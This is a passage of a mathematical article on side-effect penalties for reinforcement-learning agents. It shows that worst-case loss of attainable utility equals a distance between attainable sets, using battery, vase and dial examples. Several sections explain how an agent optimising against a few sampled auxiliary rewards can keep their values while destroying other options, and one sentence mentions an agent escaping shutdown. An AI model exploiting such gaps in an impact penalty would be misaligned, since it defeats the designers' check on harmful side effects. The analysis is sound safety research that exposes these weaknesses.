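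A violation can also be enormous even if it affects only a tiny share of cases. In an example from Calafiore and Campi, a designer wants the smallest number x that satisfies a rule for every δ between 0 and 1. For δ up to one millionth, x must be at least a million, and for every other δ, x must be at least 0. Covering every case requires x = 1,000,000, while ignoring slightly more than a millionth of the cases gives x = 0. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives a limit on the size of the worst violation as well as its probability, but this example shows that the number of draws alone cannot give a limit on the size.

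What a share of the rewards means also depends on the distribution. Calafiore and Campi note that the probabilities in their method sometimes describe how often each case occurs and sometimes how much the designer cares about it. When each state's reward is an independent random number, the probabilities describe neither, and rewards drawn from other distributions would detect other kinds of damage.

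The intended reward in Options, for example, penalizes every state with a trapped crate. If a level had 20 such states and each sampled reward assigned them independent random numbers, all 20 would fall below a third of the maximum about once in 3.5 billion draws. A sample of several thousand would almost certainly contain no such reward. To cover it, the designer has to use a known fact about the class, such as that every reward in it is a weighted sum of a few features.

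## What is the worst loss over all linear rewards?

If every candidate for the correct reward is a weighted sum of the same few features, a designer can find the worst loss without sampling any rewards. The worst loss equals a distance between the set of outcomes the agent could bring about after doing nothing and the set it could bring about after acting.

### From features to a shape

Let φ(s) be the list of a state's features, each expressed as a number, and let w be the list of their weights. A linear reward is then

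R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example. A driver can name what matters, such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the middle lane, but would struggle to say exactly how much each should count, so the features are known but the weight vector w is not. Weights can be negative, so the class includes rewards for broken vases as well as whole ones.

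The successor features of a policy, written ψ, are the expected discounted totals of each feature while the agent follows that policy. Since the weights w stay the same at every step, the policy's expected discounted reward is w · ψ. In the example of the robot with the vase and the door, the first feature is 1 when the vase is whole, and the second is 1 when the door is open. From the start, waiting forever has successor features (10, 0), pushing the door at once has (1, 9), and moving the vase first has (10, 8.1). These pairs are enough to compare the three policies under any linear reward.

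The attainable set contains the successor features of every policy the agent could follow from a given state. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) shows how to build it. The set for one action is the attainable set of the next state, shrunk by the discount factor γ and shifted by the features of the present state. If the next state is random, the set is averaged over the possibilities. The attainable set of a state is the smallest convex set that contains the sets for all its actions. It is convex because the agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start, which makes every point on the line between their successor features attainable too.

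The most the agent can earn for weights w is the largest value of w · ψ in the attainable set, which is called the set's support function at w. If w has length one, this value is how far the set extends from the origin in the direction of w. The loss for w is then how much further the set extends in that direction after the no-op than after the action, or zero if it doesn't extend further.

A common way to limit the weights is to allow every w of length at most one, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) choose this limit in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* because it lets w point in any direction.

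### The drained battery

Suppose a robot can deliver one parcel to X and one to Y. One feature counts completed deliveries to X and the other counts completed deliveries to Y, with no discounting. After the no-op, the battery has enough charge for both deliveries. The robot can deliver to neither, to X, to Y or to both, and by choosing among these at random it can reach any point in the unit square. The action being evaluated drains the battery, leaving enough charge for a delivery to either place but not both. The attainable set then shrinks to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

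| Weights for X and Y | Most attainable after the no-op | Most attainable after the action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| (0.707, −0.707) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |

When both weights are positive, the robot earns their sum with a full battery but only the larger weight with a drained one, so the loss is the smaller weight. When either weight is zero or negative, the robot gains nothing from making that delivery, and the loss is zero. If the weight vector has length at most one, the smaller weight is largest when the vector has length one and the two weights are equal, so the worst loss is 1/√2, or about 0.707.

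Measuring the distance between the sets gives the same number. The point of the square farthest from the triangle is (1, 1), where the robot makes both deliveries. The nearest point of the triangle is (½, ½), where the robot tosses a coin to decide which delivery to make. The distance between them is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.707.

### Why the worst loss is a distance

This agreement is not special to the battery. Let N be the attainable set after the no-op and A the attainable set after the action. For weights of length at most one,

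worst loss = the greatest distance from any point of N to the set A

where the distance from a point to a set means the distance to the set's nearest point. The proof is short and has two halves.

No loss can exceed this distance. For any w of length at most one, let p be the best point of N for w, and let q be the point of A nearest to p. After the action the agent can still earn w · q, so its loss is at most w · (p − q). A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the loss is at most the distance from p to q.

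The loss also reaches this distance for some reward. Let p now be the point of N farthest from A, let q be the point of A nearest to p, and let w be the unit vector from q towards p. No point of A lies further than q in the direction of w. If one did, the line from q to that point would be inside A, because A is convex, and a small step along it would lead to a point closer to p than q is. With w as the reward, the agent can therefore earn at most w · q after the action, but at least w · p after the no-op. The difference between these two values is the distance from q to p.

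The second half depends on the coin toss. If the robot with the drained battery had to commit to a fixed plan, the closest points to (1, 1) it could reach would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), both at a distance of 1. That distance would overstate the worst loss, which is 0.707 whether or not the robot randomizes.

The worst loss is zero only if N lies entirely inside A, which means that the agent can still reach every combination of feature totals it could have reached after waiting. *Prices, Profits, Proxies, and Production* (2018) proves, in an economic setting, the general rule that one closed convex set lies inside another exactly when the first set's support function is nowhere larger than the second's.

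AUP's penalty also counts gains, and so does the Hausdorff distance, which is the larger of the greatest distance from any point in N to A and the greatest distance from any point in A to N. For convex sets, it equals the largest absolute difference between their support functions over directions of length one, a standard result that *Persistence Spheres* (2026) states for three dimensions. The Hausdorff distance is therefore the largest absolute change in attainable utility for any reward in the class. In the battery example, the triangle lies inside the square, so there are no gains and the Hausdorff distance is also 0.707. For an agent that escapes shutdown, the distance from A to N could be large even if the distance from N to A is zero.

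If the weights are limited in a different way, the measure of distance must change too. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. The matching distance between two points is then the largest difference in any single feature, and the battery's worst loss is 0.5. If each weight can separately be anything from −1 to 1, the matching distance is the sum of the absolute differences across features, and the worst loss is 1. The proof still works in both cases because the measure used to limit the weights and the measure of distance are dual norms.

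### Preserving each feature is not enough

A designer who knew that only deliveries to X and Y mattered might use those two features as the auxiliary rewards. Draining the battery would then have an AUP penalty of zero, because the robot could still deliver to either X or Y. It would lose only the ability to deliver to both.

Adding rewards for pairs of features would solve the problem for two places but not for more. Suppose there are ten places, and the action leaves enough charge for any nine deliveries. A reward with positive weight on at most nine places loses nothing, but a reward with equal weights on all ten loses 0.316, the weight of one delivery. If the action instead leaves enough charge for only one delivery, the same reward loses nine times as much, about 2.85, even though every feature taken alone is still preserved.

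Random weights don't reliably reveal these losses. With two places and uniformly random directions, both weights are positive a quarter of the time, so five random rewards all show no loss 24% of the time. The average loss over all directions is 0.093, about an eighth of the worst. With ten places and charge for nine deliveries, there is a loss only when all ten weights are positive. This happens on average once in 1,024 draws, so 97% of samples of thirty rewards would show no loss.

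The robot with the vase shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The table gives its losses for each feature alone and for the worst linear combination.

| Action | Loss for "vase whole" | Loss for "door open" | Worst loss, weights of either sign | Worst loss, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the door at once | 9 | 0 | 12.7 | 9 |
| Carry the vase aside | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Push the door after moving the vase | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

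After pushing immediately, the robot can only wait, so its attainable set is the single point (1, 9). After doing nothing, the set is a triangle with corners (10, 0), (10, 7.29) and (1.9, 8.1). The corner farthest from (1, 9) is (10, 0), at a distance of 12.7. The corresponding reward values a whole vase and a closed door, and pushing immediately breaks the vase and opens the door.

Carrying the vase aside has a worst loss of 1.1 because some rewards in the class favor breaking the vase and opening the door as soon as possible, and moving the vase delays this by a step. The careful push has a worst loss of 9 because the class also contains a reward for keeping the door closed. A designer who capped the worst loss at 5 would stop the robot from ever opening the door.

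Excluding negative weights separates the actions much better. The reckless push still has a worst loss of 9, while both steps of the careful route have a worst loss of 0. These figures also count a point as attainable if some point in A has at least as much of both features, since having more of a feature never lowers a reward without negative weights. Excluding negative weights requires more knowledge from the designer, who must be sure that nobody will ever want the door closed.

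### The policies that matter

The battery example also shows why two sensible auxiliary rewards could both miss the damage. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) studies agents that know only a set of possible rewards. It calls a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward in that set. Ignoring ties, these policies are the corners of the attainable set. With a full battery, the four corners are delivering to neither place, only to X, only to Y, and to both.

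*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) illustrates that each nondominated policy is best in its own region of the space of rewards. Making both deliveries is best when both weights are positive. The drained battery removes only this policy, so losses occur only in this region. The rewards for X alone and Y alone lie on the region's edges, where one of the remaining policies does just as well. The loss grows towards the middle of the region and is greatest where the weights are equal.

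Checking the corners of N is also enough to find the worst loss. A point between two corners can't be farther from a convex set than the farther corner is, so some corner of N is always among the points farthest from A. A designer could list the nondominated policies after the no-op and measure the distance from each one's successor features to A.

The length of that list depends mainly on the number of features. In random worlds with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found an average of 10 nondominated policies when four numbers defined the reward, 760 when six did, and 6,116 when eight did. With a reward based on two attributes of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from about 3 to 11. Long lists require a lot of exact computation, though some algorithms approximate the set with far fewer policies.

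The number of policies an action removes is a poor measure of harm, because the remaining ones may be nearly as good. The worst loss can also stay the same when further options disappear. If the robot had to make exactly one delivery, it would lose the option of making none as well as the option of making both. Its attainable set would shrink to the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the average loss over rewards would rise, but the worst loss would still be 0.707. Turner's attainable utility distance is the average absolute change in attainable utility. Turner proves that, when rewards are drawn independently for each state and the agent values the distant future as much as the present, this distance strictly increases as an action closes off more of the useful long-run options.

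### Matching one policy

Abbeel and Ng used the same geometry for apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns from an expert whose reward is linear but unknown. Their algorithm finds the weights for which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats. When the margin falls to ε, some random mixture of the policies found has successor features within ε of the expert's. The mixture's return is therefore within ε of the expert's for every weight vector w of length at most one, even if the algorithm never identifies the expert's reward.

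This is called feature matching, and checking one feature at a time is safe for it because the difference between the returns of two fixed policies is linear in w. If no feature total differs by more than ε, the returns differ by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Attainable utility is not linear in w, because the best policy changes with the weights, so the drained battery can pass separate checks on X and Y and still fail on the two together.

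Feature matching guarantees the return of one policy, but other returns may become unattainable. Suppose the robot planned to deliver only to X. It can carry out this plan before and after the battery drains, with successor features of (1, 0) both times, so the plan's return is unchanged for every linear reward. But if the designer then corrects the reward to value both deliveries, the robot can no longer make both. A worst loss of at most ε limits this, because after the action the agent can still match, to within ε, the successor features of any policy it could have followed after the no-op.

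Preserving what is attainable is also a more realistic aim than finding one policy that suits every reward. Turner proves that if a class contains both a reward and its negative, any fixed policy loses at least half of the difference between the best and worst attainable values on at least one of them. The class of all weights of length at most one contains the negative of every reward in it, so this bound applies. An agent that waits for a correction can change its policy, so its worst loss can still be zero.

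The worst loss grows gradually as the correct reward departs from linearity. Abbeel and Ng note that their guarantee also weakens gradually when the features don't capture the reward exactly. If the correct reward differs from a linear one by at most δ in every state, each optimal value changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), and the loss can grow by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and δ at 0.01, this adds at most 0.18. But if the designer forgets a feature that matters as much as the vase, δ could be close to 1, and the bound would allow an extra loss of about 18, more than the worst loss from smashing the vase.

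## What do solved rewards prove about rewards nobody sampled?

A reward is solved if the agent has computed its optimal value both after the action in question and after the no-op. An AUP penalty of zero means that these two values are equal for every solved reward. That alone does not constrain rewards that point in other directions. The designer can get guarantees about unsolved rewards, but only by solving a great many rewards or storing more than their optimal values.

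### How everything else can disappear

Suppose a robot can turn two dials, each to any setting from −1 to 1. The two features are the final settings, and there is no discounting. After the no-op, the attainable set is the square with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The action jams both dials at 1, which shrinks the attainable set to the point (1, 1).

The designer has two auxiliary rewards, each equal to one dial's setting. Each has a value of 1 both before and after the dials jam, so the AUP penalty is zero. But the value of a reward for turning the first dial down, with weights (−1, 0), falls from 1 to −1, a loss of 2. The worst loss over weights of length at most one is the distance from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), or about 2.83.

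The same thing can happen with any number K of auxiliary rewards. For each one, take a policy that is optimal after the no-op, and suppose the action leaves the agent with only those K policies. Each auxiliary reward keeps its value because its best policy is still available, and none gains because the action adds no new policies. The penalty is zero, even though the attainable set has shrunk to K points and the mixtures between them. Some of Regan and Boutilier's random worlds had thousands of nondominated policies, and an action that removed all but 30 of them could leave the values of 30 sampled rewards unchanged.

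A random accident would seldom spare exactly the right policies, but an AUP agent chooses its actions with the sampled rewards in view.

Sampling more random rewards would not expose the jammed dials if all their weights were positive, because (1, 1) is the best corner for every such reward. When Turner and colleagues let their SafeLife autoencoder use up to 64 numbers, they drew the weight on each number uniformly between 0 and 1, so they could never draw a reward for lowering any of those numbers. Positive weights cover a quarter of all directions with two features, but only one part in 2^64, or about 18 quintillion, with 64.

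In the small grid levels, requiring positive rewards was less restrictive because each state had its own reward. Adding a constant to every state's reward raises the values after the action and after the no-op by the same amount, as long as the episode continues. Any reward therefore has a positive version with the same losses. In SafeLife, the encoder's numbers don't add up to a constant, so rewards can't be shifted this way.

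### Covering the class with a net

Optimal values change smoothly with the reward, so a solved reward does prove something about its neighbors. Suppose no state's feature vector is longer than 1, and let d be the distance from some weight vector w to the nearest solved one. The two rewards then differ by at most d in any state. Under any fixed policy, their discounted totals differ by at most d + γd + γ²d + …, which is d/(1 − γ), so their optimal values differ by no more than that either. Compared with the solved reward, w may be worth more after the no-op and less after the action, each by up to this amount. Therefore

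loss at w ≤ loss at the nearest solved reward + 2d/(1 − γ)

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a bound of the same form, but on how much reward an agent gives up on a new task when it combines policies learned for earlier tasks. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends this kind of bound to tasks that differ in both their rewards and how actions change the world.

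To cover the whole linear class, the designer needs a net, which is a set of solved rewards chosen so that every weight vector lies within a radius r of one of them. The worst loss in the class is then at most the largest loss in the net plus 2r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the extra term is 2, compared with an upper limit of 20 on any loss in this class.

Shortening a weight vector only shrinks its loss, so the net only has to cover vectors of length one. With two features, 32 evenly spaced directions are enough, but more features require far more. A standard way to build a net is to keep adding vectors that are more than r from all the others until no more fit. Balls of radius r/2 around these vectors don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + r/2. Comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 2/r)^n of them for n features. For ten features and a radius of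 0.1, this limit is 21^10, or about 17 trillion rewards. Better placement would reduce the number, but even the best net for vectors of length one needs several billion.

The bound is also pessimistic, because rewards that are far apart can have the same optimal policy. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) studies agents that act on an approximate reconstruction of a reward, and it bounds how much of the true reward they lose. This second bound depends on both the reconstruction error and how much the optimal policies for the true and reconstructed rewards differ in the states they visit. If either is zero, the agent loses nothing.

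### Keeping the policies as well as the values

An agent that solves a reward has an optimal policy for it, and that policy's successor features give the policy's return under every other linear reward. Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, use this to bound the optimal value of a new reward from above and below.

The lower bound on the optimal value for a new reward is the return of the best stored policy under that reward, since the agent could follow that policy. The upper bound comes from writing the new reward as a combination of solved rewards, w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …, in which no α is negative. A policy's return under w is the same combination of its returns under the solved rewards. None of those returns can exceed the corresponding optimal value, so no policy's return under w can exceed the same combination of the optimal values.

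Nemecek and Parr use the bracket to decide whether an agent with a new task can reuse an old policy or should learn another. The same two facts also bound a side effect, if we apply the upper one to the no-op and the lower one to the action:

loss at w ≤ Σᵢ αᵢ Q(s, ∅; wᵢ) − maxⱼ w · ψⱼ

Here the ψⱼ are the successor features of stored policies that begin with the action. A negative result means a loss of zero. The factor 1/(1 − γ) no longer appears.

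The drained battery shows how much this helps. The robot can deliver to X, to Y or to both with a full battery, but can make only one delivery with a drained one. Suppose the designer has not solved the reward with weights (0.8, 0.6). The table gives upper bounds on its loss for the action that drains the battery and for a harmless action that leaves it full. For the net, √2 replaces 1/(1 − γ), because there is no discounting and no policy's feature totals have length above √2.

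| Method | Solved rewards | Battery drained | Battery left full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | X alone, Y alone | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Net | The same, plus equal weights | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| Bracket | X alone, Y alone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bracket | The same, plus equal weights | 0.6 | 0 |
| True loss | | 0.6 | 0 |

With only the rewards for X and Y solved, the AUP penalty is zero for both actions, but the bracket allows for a loss of 0.6 from either one. For the harmless action, this is a false alarm caused by a tie. Delivering only to X and delivering to both places are equally good under the reward that counts only X, and the table assumes the robot stored the shorter trip. Solving the reward with equal weights makes the robot store the policy of delivering to both, which removes the false alarm.

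Swapping the two halves can prove that harm has occurred. With a full battery, the stored policy of delivering to both places earns 1.4. The reward (0.8, 0.6) equals 0.2 times the reward for X plus about 0.85 times the equal-weights reward. After the battery drains, the optimal values of those two rewards are 1 and 0.707, so no policy can earn more than 0.8 and the loss is at least 0.6. Writing the same reward as 0.8 times the reward for X plus 0.6 times the reward for Y gives an upper limit of 1.4, which doesn't rule out zero loss. Nemecek and Parr find the best combination with a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

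The bracket gives no upper limit for a reward that isn't a non-negative combination of solved ones. In the dial example, no such combination of the designer's two auxiliary rewards has the weights (−1, 0), so the calculation correctly gives no upper limit on the loss. With one auxiliary reward, as in the main SafeLife experiments, the bracket gives an upper limit only for positive multiples of that reward.

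Solving for each feature and its negative as rewards is enough to bound the optimal value for every weight vector. For ten features this takes 20 rewards instead of trillions, though the bound may be loose. If the attainable set were close to a ball of radius 1, the optimal value would be about 1 for every weight vector of length one, but the upper bound for equal weights would be 3.16.

Nemecek and Parr tested the bracket in a grid world with 12 basic tasks and 1,573 combinations of them. Their agent learned a new policy only if the bracket left room for an improvement of more than 10%, which let it skip learning about two thirds of the time. The limit based on the distance between rewards exceeded their upper limit by much more than the width of the bracket. On a simulated robot arm, the stored policies were already close to optimal, but the upper limit stayed well above their performance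 unless the agent solved many more tasks. A wide bracket may therefore come more from missing knowledge than from harm.

Learning errors also affect the two halves differently. Any policy, however poor, gives a valid lower limit if the agent measures its return correctly. The upper limit requires optimal values, or at least values that are not too low. If a neural network stops learning early and underestimates what was attainable after the no-op, the calculation can certify a harmful action as safe. Nemecek and Parr include an error term in their theorem but assume small errors in their experiments.

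Guarantees are harder to get for rewards that combine solved ones nonlinearly. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds for some classes of combination, with a correction for the nonlinearity. *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) offers approximate bounds for a wider range of combinations, but warns that these bounds may be wrong and could lead an agent to discard optimal actions.

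### Choosing which rewards to solve

The result in the battery example depended on the equal-weights reward. An algorithm called optimistic linear support finds such rewards automatically. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) adapted it for agents that store successor features.

The algorithm begins by solving the reward for each feature alone. It then looks for corner weights, where the best stored policy changes. In each region between corner weights, the return of the best stored policy is linear in the weights, while the optimal value is convex, meaning it can only curve upwards. The difference between them is therefore also convex, so it is largest at one of the region's corners. The stored policies therefore always fall furthest short of the optimal value at a corner weight.

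For each corner weight, the algorithm computes the most any policy could earn at that weight, given the values it has already found. Alegre and colleagues prove that this limit equals Nemecek and Parr's upper limit. The algorithm solves the reward with the most room for improvement, stores its policy, finds the new corner weights and repeats. It stops when the room for improvement at every corner weight is no greater than a chosen threshold.

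Suppose the robot with the full battery has solved X and Y and stored a policy for each that makes one delivery. The two policies tie at the weights (½, ½), where both earn ½, but the known values allow an optimal value as high as 1. The algorithm therefore solves this reward and finds a policy that makes both deliveries, which is optimal for all non-negative weights. With a drained battery, it solves the same reward and finds no improvement. In both cases, it has exact values for all non-negative weights after solving three rewards. Comparing the two runs gives the exact loss from draining the battery for every reward with non-negative weights.

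If both runs stop when at most ε of improvement is still possible, the estimated loss at any covered reward is within ε of the true loss. This is much stronger than a guarantee for most rewards, but it again requires the solved rewards to have been solved correctly.

Alegre and colleagues consider only non-negative weights that add up to 1, reasoning that multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its optimal policy. This scaling can't make a negative weight positive, so a designer who needs negative weights too has to add the negative of each feature as an extra feature.

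Fewer policies may be enough if the agent can switch between them. In one test, an agent steering a submarine had to weigh the value of a treasure against the time taken to reach it. After solving the rewards for three weightings, the agent could recover an optimal policy for every other weighting. In each state, it chose the action that gave the best result under the new weighting when followed by one of the stored policies.

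However, the number of policies needed to cover all linear rewards often grows exponentially with the number of features, as Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*. Their method stores fewer policies and trains another policy to switch among them according to the state and the reward. In a mining simulation with three features, it came close to optimal performance with two or three stored policies. A bound on side effects would still depend on how well the method learns the switching policy.

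### Low scores are not losses

Zahavy and colleagues use a different worst case, the reward for which the best policy stored so far scores lowest. Their algorithm finds this reward among weight vectors of length at most one, trains a policy for it, stores that policy, and repeats until the lowest score stops rising.

Choosing rewards in this way took fewer policies than two simpler methods, one that trained on random rewards and one that trained on one feature at a time. On 500 random test rewards, four policies were enough to reach an average score that the simpler methods reached with seven and nine.

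But a reward with a low score need not have a large loss. If a reward punishes every outcome equally, every policy scores equally badly, so no action can make the score worse. In the grid world that Zahavy and colleagues used, exactly one of n features is present in each state, so a reward with a weight of −1/√n on every feature gives all policies the same score. No set of policies can guarantee a worst-case score higher than that. The search reached this limit, and its worst-case reward was this uniform one, which has zero loss for every action.

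The lowest score differs from the worst loss because it is minus the distance from the origin to the nearest mixture of the stored policies' successor features, while the worst loss depends on the distance between what was attainable after the no-op and what is attainable after the action. The designer could adapt the search by measuring from the successor features of a policy available after the no-op instead of from the origin. The search would then look at the policies available after the action and find the reward for which they fall furthest short of that no-op policy. This is essentially Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship algorithm with the no-op policy as the expert, and the designer would have to repeat it for each corner of the set of successor features attainable after the no-op.

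When Alegre and colleagues compared the two approaches, the worst-case search stopped improving early and ended with a less useful set of policies than optimistic linear support. But they tested only non-negative weights. Zahavy and colleagues had noted that their search produces varied rewards when the weights range over a ball, but might not do so for other classes.

### Computing the attainable set

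Brantley and colleagues try to compute the attainable sets directly, so that the designer can read off the optimal value of any linear reward. They start with a set containing only zero for each state, which describes an agent with no steps left. They then repeatedly apply the set-valued Bellman backup, which builds each state's set for one more step from the sets of the states that could come next. Each round shrinks the largest distance between these sets and the true ones to at most γ times its previous value. With γ at 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of the initial error.

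The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, because their description can grow faster than exponentially with the number of rounds. Brantley and colleagues therefore fix a list of random directions and keep only each set's farthest point in each direction. The approximate set consists of these points and their mixtures, like the set of K survivors that can fool AUP.

The experiments used 50, 100 and 175 directions in three small worlds: a grid with two features, a version of that grid in which the agent couldn't see its exact position, and a simulated car on a hill, with nine features. The error was how much a further backup would change the set's extent, measured both in the directions on the list and in new random ones. In the new directions, the error leveled off above zero however many rounds were run. Keeping more points reduced it. It was larger with nine features than with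 two, but these were different worlds, so the number of features may not be the only reason.

Keeping only the farthest points can also make the calculation unstable. Brantley and colleagues draw two almost identical shapes whose farthest points in the same few directions span very different areas, so a tiny change in one round could cause a large change in the next. The method still converged quickly in their experiments, but they also describe a version that is guaranteed to converge. It starts from a policy that is always available, such as staying idle (AUP's no-op), and discards a point only when it finds a better one in the same direction.

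This version stores only outcomes that the agent can achieve, so it never overstates what is attainable after an action. It can understate what was attainable after the no-op, but if one more exact backup would move the final sets by at most ε, they are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. For every weight vector of length at most one, the loss is then at most the stored value after the no-op minus the stored value after the action, plus ε/(1 − γ).

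Testing random directions can only estimate ε, which would bring back the original problem. But in a small deterministic world, the designer can calculate it. With five actions and 175 stored points per state, an exact backup has at most 875 corners, and ε is the greatest distance from any of them to the stored set. Random transitions make this much harder, because the backup must include every combination of stored points, one from each possible next state.

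## What changes when the class is all bounded or all Lipschitz rewards?

Guarantees for linear rewards depend on a list of features that must include everything that matters to the correct reward. The bounded class needs no features, and the Lipschitz class needs only a distance between states. For both, the worst loss is still a distance between what the agent could do after the no-op and what it can do after the action. For bounded rewards, a single test can limit the loss of every reward in the class.

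### How the classes fit together

A reward R belongs to the bounded class if 0 ≤ R(s) ≤ 1 for every state s. Nothing else restricts it, so R can be 1 in one state and 0 in another that looks almost identical.

The Lipschitz class excludes such jumps. It requires a metric d, which gives the distance between any two states, and it contains every reward R for which

|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y

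The definition needs no separate Lipschitz constant, because doubling every distance allows rewards that vary twice as steeply. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) uses the same condition for rewards that also depend on the action, with a metric on state-action pairs.

With a suitable metric, the Lipschitz class contains either the linear class or the bounded class. If the distance between two states is the distance between their feature vectors, a linear reward differs between them by at most that distance times the length of its weight vector. Every linear reward whose weight vector has length at most one is therefore Lipschitz.

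Suppose instead that any two distinct states are at distance 1. The Lipschitz condition then requires only that a reward's highest and lowest values differ by at most 1. Every bounded reward satisfies this condition, and any other reward that satisfies it is a bounded reward plus a constant. Adding a constant does not change any loss, so the two classes have the same worst loss.

There is a limit in the other direction too. If no two states are more than D apart, every Lipschitz reward is D times a bounded reward, plus a constant. When d is the distance between features, therefore,

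worst linear loss ≤ worst Lipschitz loss ≤ D × worst bounded loss

### From features to time spent in each state

Any reward that depends only on the state becomes linear if each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. A policy's successor features are then its occupancy measure p, the expected discounted time it spends in each state. These times add up to 1/(1 − γ). The policy's return is R · p, the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the time spent there.

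Let N be the set of occupancy measures attainable after the no-op and A the set attainable after the action. The agent picks the best p in N for a given reward, or the best q in A, so the worst loss is the largest value over R and p of

min over q in A of R · (p − q)

In this formula, the reward is fixed first and the agent then chooses q to suit it. The distance from p to A reverses this order, with q chosen first, as the point of A nearest to p, and then the reward that separates p and q most. Both orders give the same value by the minimax theorem, which applies because R · (p − q) is linear in R and in q, the class of rewards is convex, and A is convex, closed and bounded. The worst loss is therefore again the greatest distance from any point of N to A, where the distance between p and q is the largest value of R · (p − q) over all rewards R in the class. *Computational Optimal Transport*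 (2018) describes distances of this kind as dual norms.

For bounded rewards, the largest difference in return comes from a reward of 1 wherever p spends more time than q and 0 everywhere else. This difference is the total variation distance, which is the amount of time under p that has no match in the same state under q. For Lipschitz rewards, the largest difference is the Wasserstein distance, by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. If p and q are two ways of heaping the same amount of sand over the states, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where the work of moving a grain is the distance it travels.

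Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, describe both distances for probability distributions, which sum to 1. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) scales occupancy measures to sum to 1 too, so it divides the Wasserstein distance by 1 − γ to get its bound on the difference in return.

The table gives the worst losses for the robot with the vase and the door when γ = 0.9. The Lipschitz column uses the distance between feature vectors that record whether the vase is whole and whether the door is open.

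| Action | Bounded rewards | Lipschitz rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Push the door at once | 9 | 12.7 |
| Carry the vase aside | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Push the door after moving the vase | 9 | 9 |

The columns have different scales because a Lipschitz reward can vary by up to √2 between these states. In the bounded column, opening the door carefully is as bad as smashing the vase, because either way the robot spends 9 units of time in a state other than the one it could have stayed in. Total variation ignores how different the two states are.

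### What the state metric decides

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and an agent that enters either of two states stays there forever. If the states are 0.2 apart, a Lipschitz reward differs between them by at most 0.2 per step, so their values differ by at most 0.2 × 100 = 20. A bounded reward can be 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so their values can differ by 100.

The same change can cause no loss under any linear reward. Suppose the only feature is a room's temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the no-op, the room stays at 0.5 forever. After the action, the agent can set it permanently to 0.3 or 0.7 but to nothing in between. A linear reward rises or falls steadily with temperature, so one of the new settings is always at least as good as 0.5, and the loss is zero. A Lipschitz reward that is highest at 0.5 and falls off on both sides makes the new states worth 20 less, and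 a bounded reward that is positive only at 0.5 makes them worth 100 less.

The metric thus sets how much each difference between states can matter. If it counts broken vases, the penalty for breaking a hundred can be a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. SafeLife's side-effect score is similar, since it is a Wasserstein distance between two arrangements of green cells. With total variation, breaking one vase can already bring the maximum penalty. Gibbs and Su prove that, on a finite set of states, the Wasserstein distance is at least the total variation distance times the smallest gap between two states, and at most the total variation distance times the largest gap.

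A bad metric can leave the correct reward outside the class. If the metric compares camera images pixel by pixel, a room with a living person may be very close to the same room with a dead one. The correct reward gives the two rooms very different values, so it isn't Lipschitz under that metric and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Even with a good metric, two nearby states can have very different values. A robot one centimeter short of a cliff edge is close to a robot one centimeter past it, but only the second is about to fall. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which studies when an agent can trust its model of the world, uses the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual next states to bound the error in value. The bound assumes that the value function is Lipschitz, which the paper calls indispensable. A designer therefore can't certify an action just by checking that it leads to a state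 close to the one the no-op leads to. Occupancy measures avoid this problem because they include everything that happens afterwards.

Another solution is to build the future into the distance. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) does this for a single known reward, and proves that the resulting distance limits the difference in optimal value between two states. Replacing the difference in that reward with d(x, y) extends the argument to every Lipschitz reward. The new distance D* satisfies

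D*(x, y) = d(x, y) + γ × the largest Wasserstein distance, over all actions, between the next states from x and from y

where the Wasserstein distance uses D* itself as the cost of moving between states. For the two permanent states, D* = 0.2 + 0.99 × D*, so D* is 20, as before. The limit can be loose in other cases, because it compares the same action in both states even when the agent would do better to choose different ones.

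### A way back limits every loss

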